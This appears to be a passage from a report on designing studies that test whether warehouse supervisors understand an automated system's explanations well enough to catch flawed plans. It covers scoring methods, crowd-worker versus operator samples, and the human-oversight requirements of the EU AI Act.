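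The researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data. They fit one statistical model to all 2,520 decisions, allowing for differences between people and between cases, so that one person's answers aren't treated as independent. The model also helps with perfect scores. If a supervisor approves all 12 good plans, z(1) is infinite and d′ has no value. A common correction for individual scores adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of plans, which turns 12 out of 12 into 12.5 out of 13.

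If the company later wants to shorten the explanation, it should decide beforehand how much worse a result it will accept. Baer and colleagues set such a margin at 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 predictions. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points when they reduced the overlap of the highlighting from 70 to 55 per cent, and by 6.6 points when they reduced it from 100 to 85 per cent. Neither drop was significant, but the data ruled out a loss of 10 points only for the step from 70 to 55 per cent.

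In a retest two weeks later, everyone judges 12 new cases with only the verdict on the screen. This tests whether supervisors still remember the conditions. They then judge 12 more with their group's original text restored, except that the explanation now contains a different condition, such as a new starting cell. A supervisor who has stopped reading the familiar message will apply the old condition.

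Half of the plans in this test should not run. That makes the test an efficient way to measure sensitivity, but bad plans are much rarer in normal warehouse work. Supervisors who have seen hundreds of good plans in a row may stop looking for bad ones. Before relying on the results, the company should also run a long simulated shift in which only a few plans are flawed.

### Crowd workers and real operators

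It is much easier to recruit 105 people online than to find 105 warehouse supervisors. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) shows the drawbacks each choice can have. The study tested explanations of drone behaviour on Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with no experience of operating drones, and on people with relevant knowledge, such as licensed pilots and developers.

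Of the 109 crowd workers who passed the entry test, the researchers discarded 31 for vague or irrelevant answers, 2 for not watching the whole video and 1 for an incomplete response. That should leave 75 people, but the analysis covers 78. Discarding more than a quarter of the sample for poor answers is also a problem, because the remaining people may be unusually careful readers. The expert sample was weak too, because its 35 responses came from only five people, who each answered seven times.

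Crowd workers are a sensible choice for finding confusing sentences and choosing between drafts. If most of them misread a message, a supervisor may well misread it too. A good result is less informative, because crowd workers don't have knowledge of the warehouse that could help or mislead them, and they have no deliveries falling behind schedule or colleagues on the floor. Similar doubts apply to participants from universities and research institutes, as in the study of operator expertise.

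If a company can find only 20 supervisors, it could run the full test on crowd workers and then give the supervisors the same cases. Twenty people are too few to measure a modest benefit but enough to reveal a serious misunderstanding that several of them share. Mueller and colleagues urge researchers to report participants, instructions, procedures, measures and control conditions in the detail that experimental psychologists expect. Readers could then judge how closely the people tested resemble the operators.

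### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. A comprehension test could measure these abilities, but the article doesn't require one. A provider could supply clear instructions and a stop button without finding out whether supervisors approve flawed plans.

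The oversight duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

The EU's data protection supervisor warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes and is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful ones (EDPS, 2025). Ana would satisfy a rule that only required a person to approve each plan, but she would approve 60 per cent of the flawed plans.
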